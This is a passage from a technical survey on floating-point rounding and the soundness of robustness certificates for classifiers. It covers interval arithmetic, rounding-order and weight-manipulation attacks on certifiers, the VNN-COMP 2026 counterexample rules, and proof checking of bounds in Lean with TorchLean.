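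Suppose a computer keeps four decimal places and has to divide 3 by 7 to get the l_∞ radius in the running example. The exact value is 0.428571…, and rounding to the nearest value gives 0.4286. This is unsound, because moving every feature by 0.4286 lowers the score by 7 × 0.4286 = 3.0002, and the score is only 3. Interval arithmetic gives

3/7 ∈ [0.4285, 0.4286]

and the program reports the lower limit. A change of 0.4285 lowers the score by at most 2.9995, so the decision survives.

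For the full formula, the program computes intervals for |s| and ||w||_q, divides the lower limit of |s| by the upper limit of ||w||_q, and rounds the result down. Jin and colleagues prove that this is sound whenever the radius is sound in real arithmetic and every operation has a sound interval version. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers no longer found any violations.

In the single-precision example, −2²⁴ − 1 lies in the interval [−16,777,218, −16,777,216]. Adding 2²⁴ gives [−2, 0], and adding the bias gives [0, 2]. The lower limit of the score is zero, so the program certifies no positive radius, which is sound but unhelpful because the true radius is 1/3.

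### The classifier that actually runs

Interval arithmetic encloses the exact score, but the deployed classifier computes a rounded one. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that an interval containing the exact score may not contain the rounded one. In double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when evaluated left to right, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. If a verifier adds the terms in the second order, its interval is [1, 1], which contains the exact answer but not the 0 that a deployed program using the first order would compute.

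The order of additions can depend on the hardware and vary between runs. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound what these networks did when deployed.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a certifier that uses exact fractions, so the network's own rounding is the only source of error. For three ordinary image classifiers in single precision, Murray found false certificates only at l_2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search of ordinary 8-bit images found none at the usual radii, such as 0.3 for MNIST.

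An attacker who controls the weights can cause a certifier to issue false certificates. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in real arithmetic, but in floating point the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another 8-bit image within the radius that the network classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9%.

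A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead bounds the effect of rounding over the whole ball and requires the score gap to exceed Lε, the Lipschitz constant times the radius, by more than this bound. The method rejected every false certificate from the experiments. It also rejected a few correct ones, and more on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment recovered most of those lost.

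### How VNN-COMP 2026 validates counterexamples

The verification competition VNN-COMP needs a rule for deciding whether a counterexample is real when the network's output is close to the boundary. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by up to a small tolerance. Relaxing the limits changes the problem, so one program could prove a network robust within radius ε while another found a counterexample slightly outside it, and both could count as correct.

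Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. The submitted input must satisfy the original limits with no tolerance. The organisers ignore the program's reported output and run the network on the input themselves, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. If the resulting output violates the property, again with no tolerance, the counterexample is valid and refutes any program's claim to have proved the property.

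Some counterexamples produce outputs that violate the property only if an error of up to 10⁻⁴ is allowed. They earn full points because rounding may explain the difference, but they can't be used to penalise another program. The organisers acknowledge that the reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so borderline cases may come out differently elsewhere. Fixing the software makes the verdict reproducible, but the verdict still depends on that software.

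The same approach works for checking a single radius. A useful counterexample is an input stored with every digit, so that anyone can check that it lies within the stated radius and run the classifier on it to confirm that the label changes.

### What a proof assistant can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but a proof of robustness may involve thousands of intermediate bounds. A proof assistant, which verifies each step of a formal argument, can check these bounds without relying on the program that produced them. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) does this in the proof assistant Lean. It defines a network as a graph of operations, each defined mathematically. An outside program supplies a certificate containing bounds on the graph's intermediate values, which it may find by any method. TorchLean recomputes each bound from the ones before it and rejects the certificate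 if any bound doesn't match. It then checks that the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. If both checks pass, a theorem in Lean implies that the decision is the same throughout the region.

George and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier for 64-pixel images of handwritten digits, using an l_∞ radius of 0.02. The classifier was correct on 349 of 360 test images, and TorchLean certified 318. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average. The check bounds each class's score separately, so the exact formula might certify more images.

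For neural networks, the checked bounds are still weaker than the best unchecked ones. On 30 properties of an MNIST network, TorchLean proved 6, while an outside program running α-CROWN reported 13. The other results would count as proved only after TorchLean replayed their bounds.

The theorem concerns the graph inside Lean, so we still have to trust several steps before and after it. A separate Python program converts competition networks and properties into TorchLean's format, and a mistake there would produce a valid proof about the wrong network. The proof also doesn't cover the code that runs on graphics processors or the processors' floating-point arithmetic. TorchLean includes a formal model of single-precision arithmetic, but George and colleagues leave it to future work to show that real hardware matches the model. Their checks on the competition-style properties also use Lean's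 fast built-in floating-point numbers, and Lean can't prove how those numbers behave.
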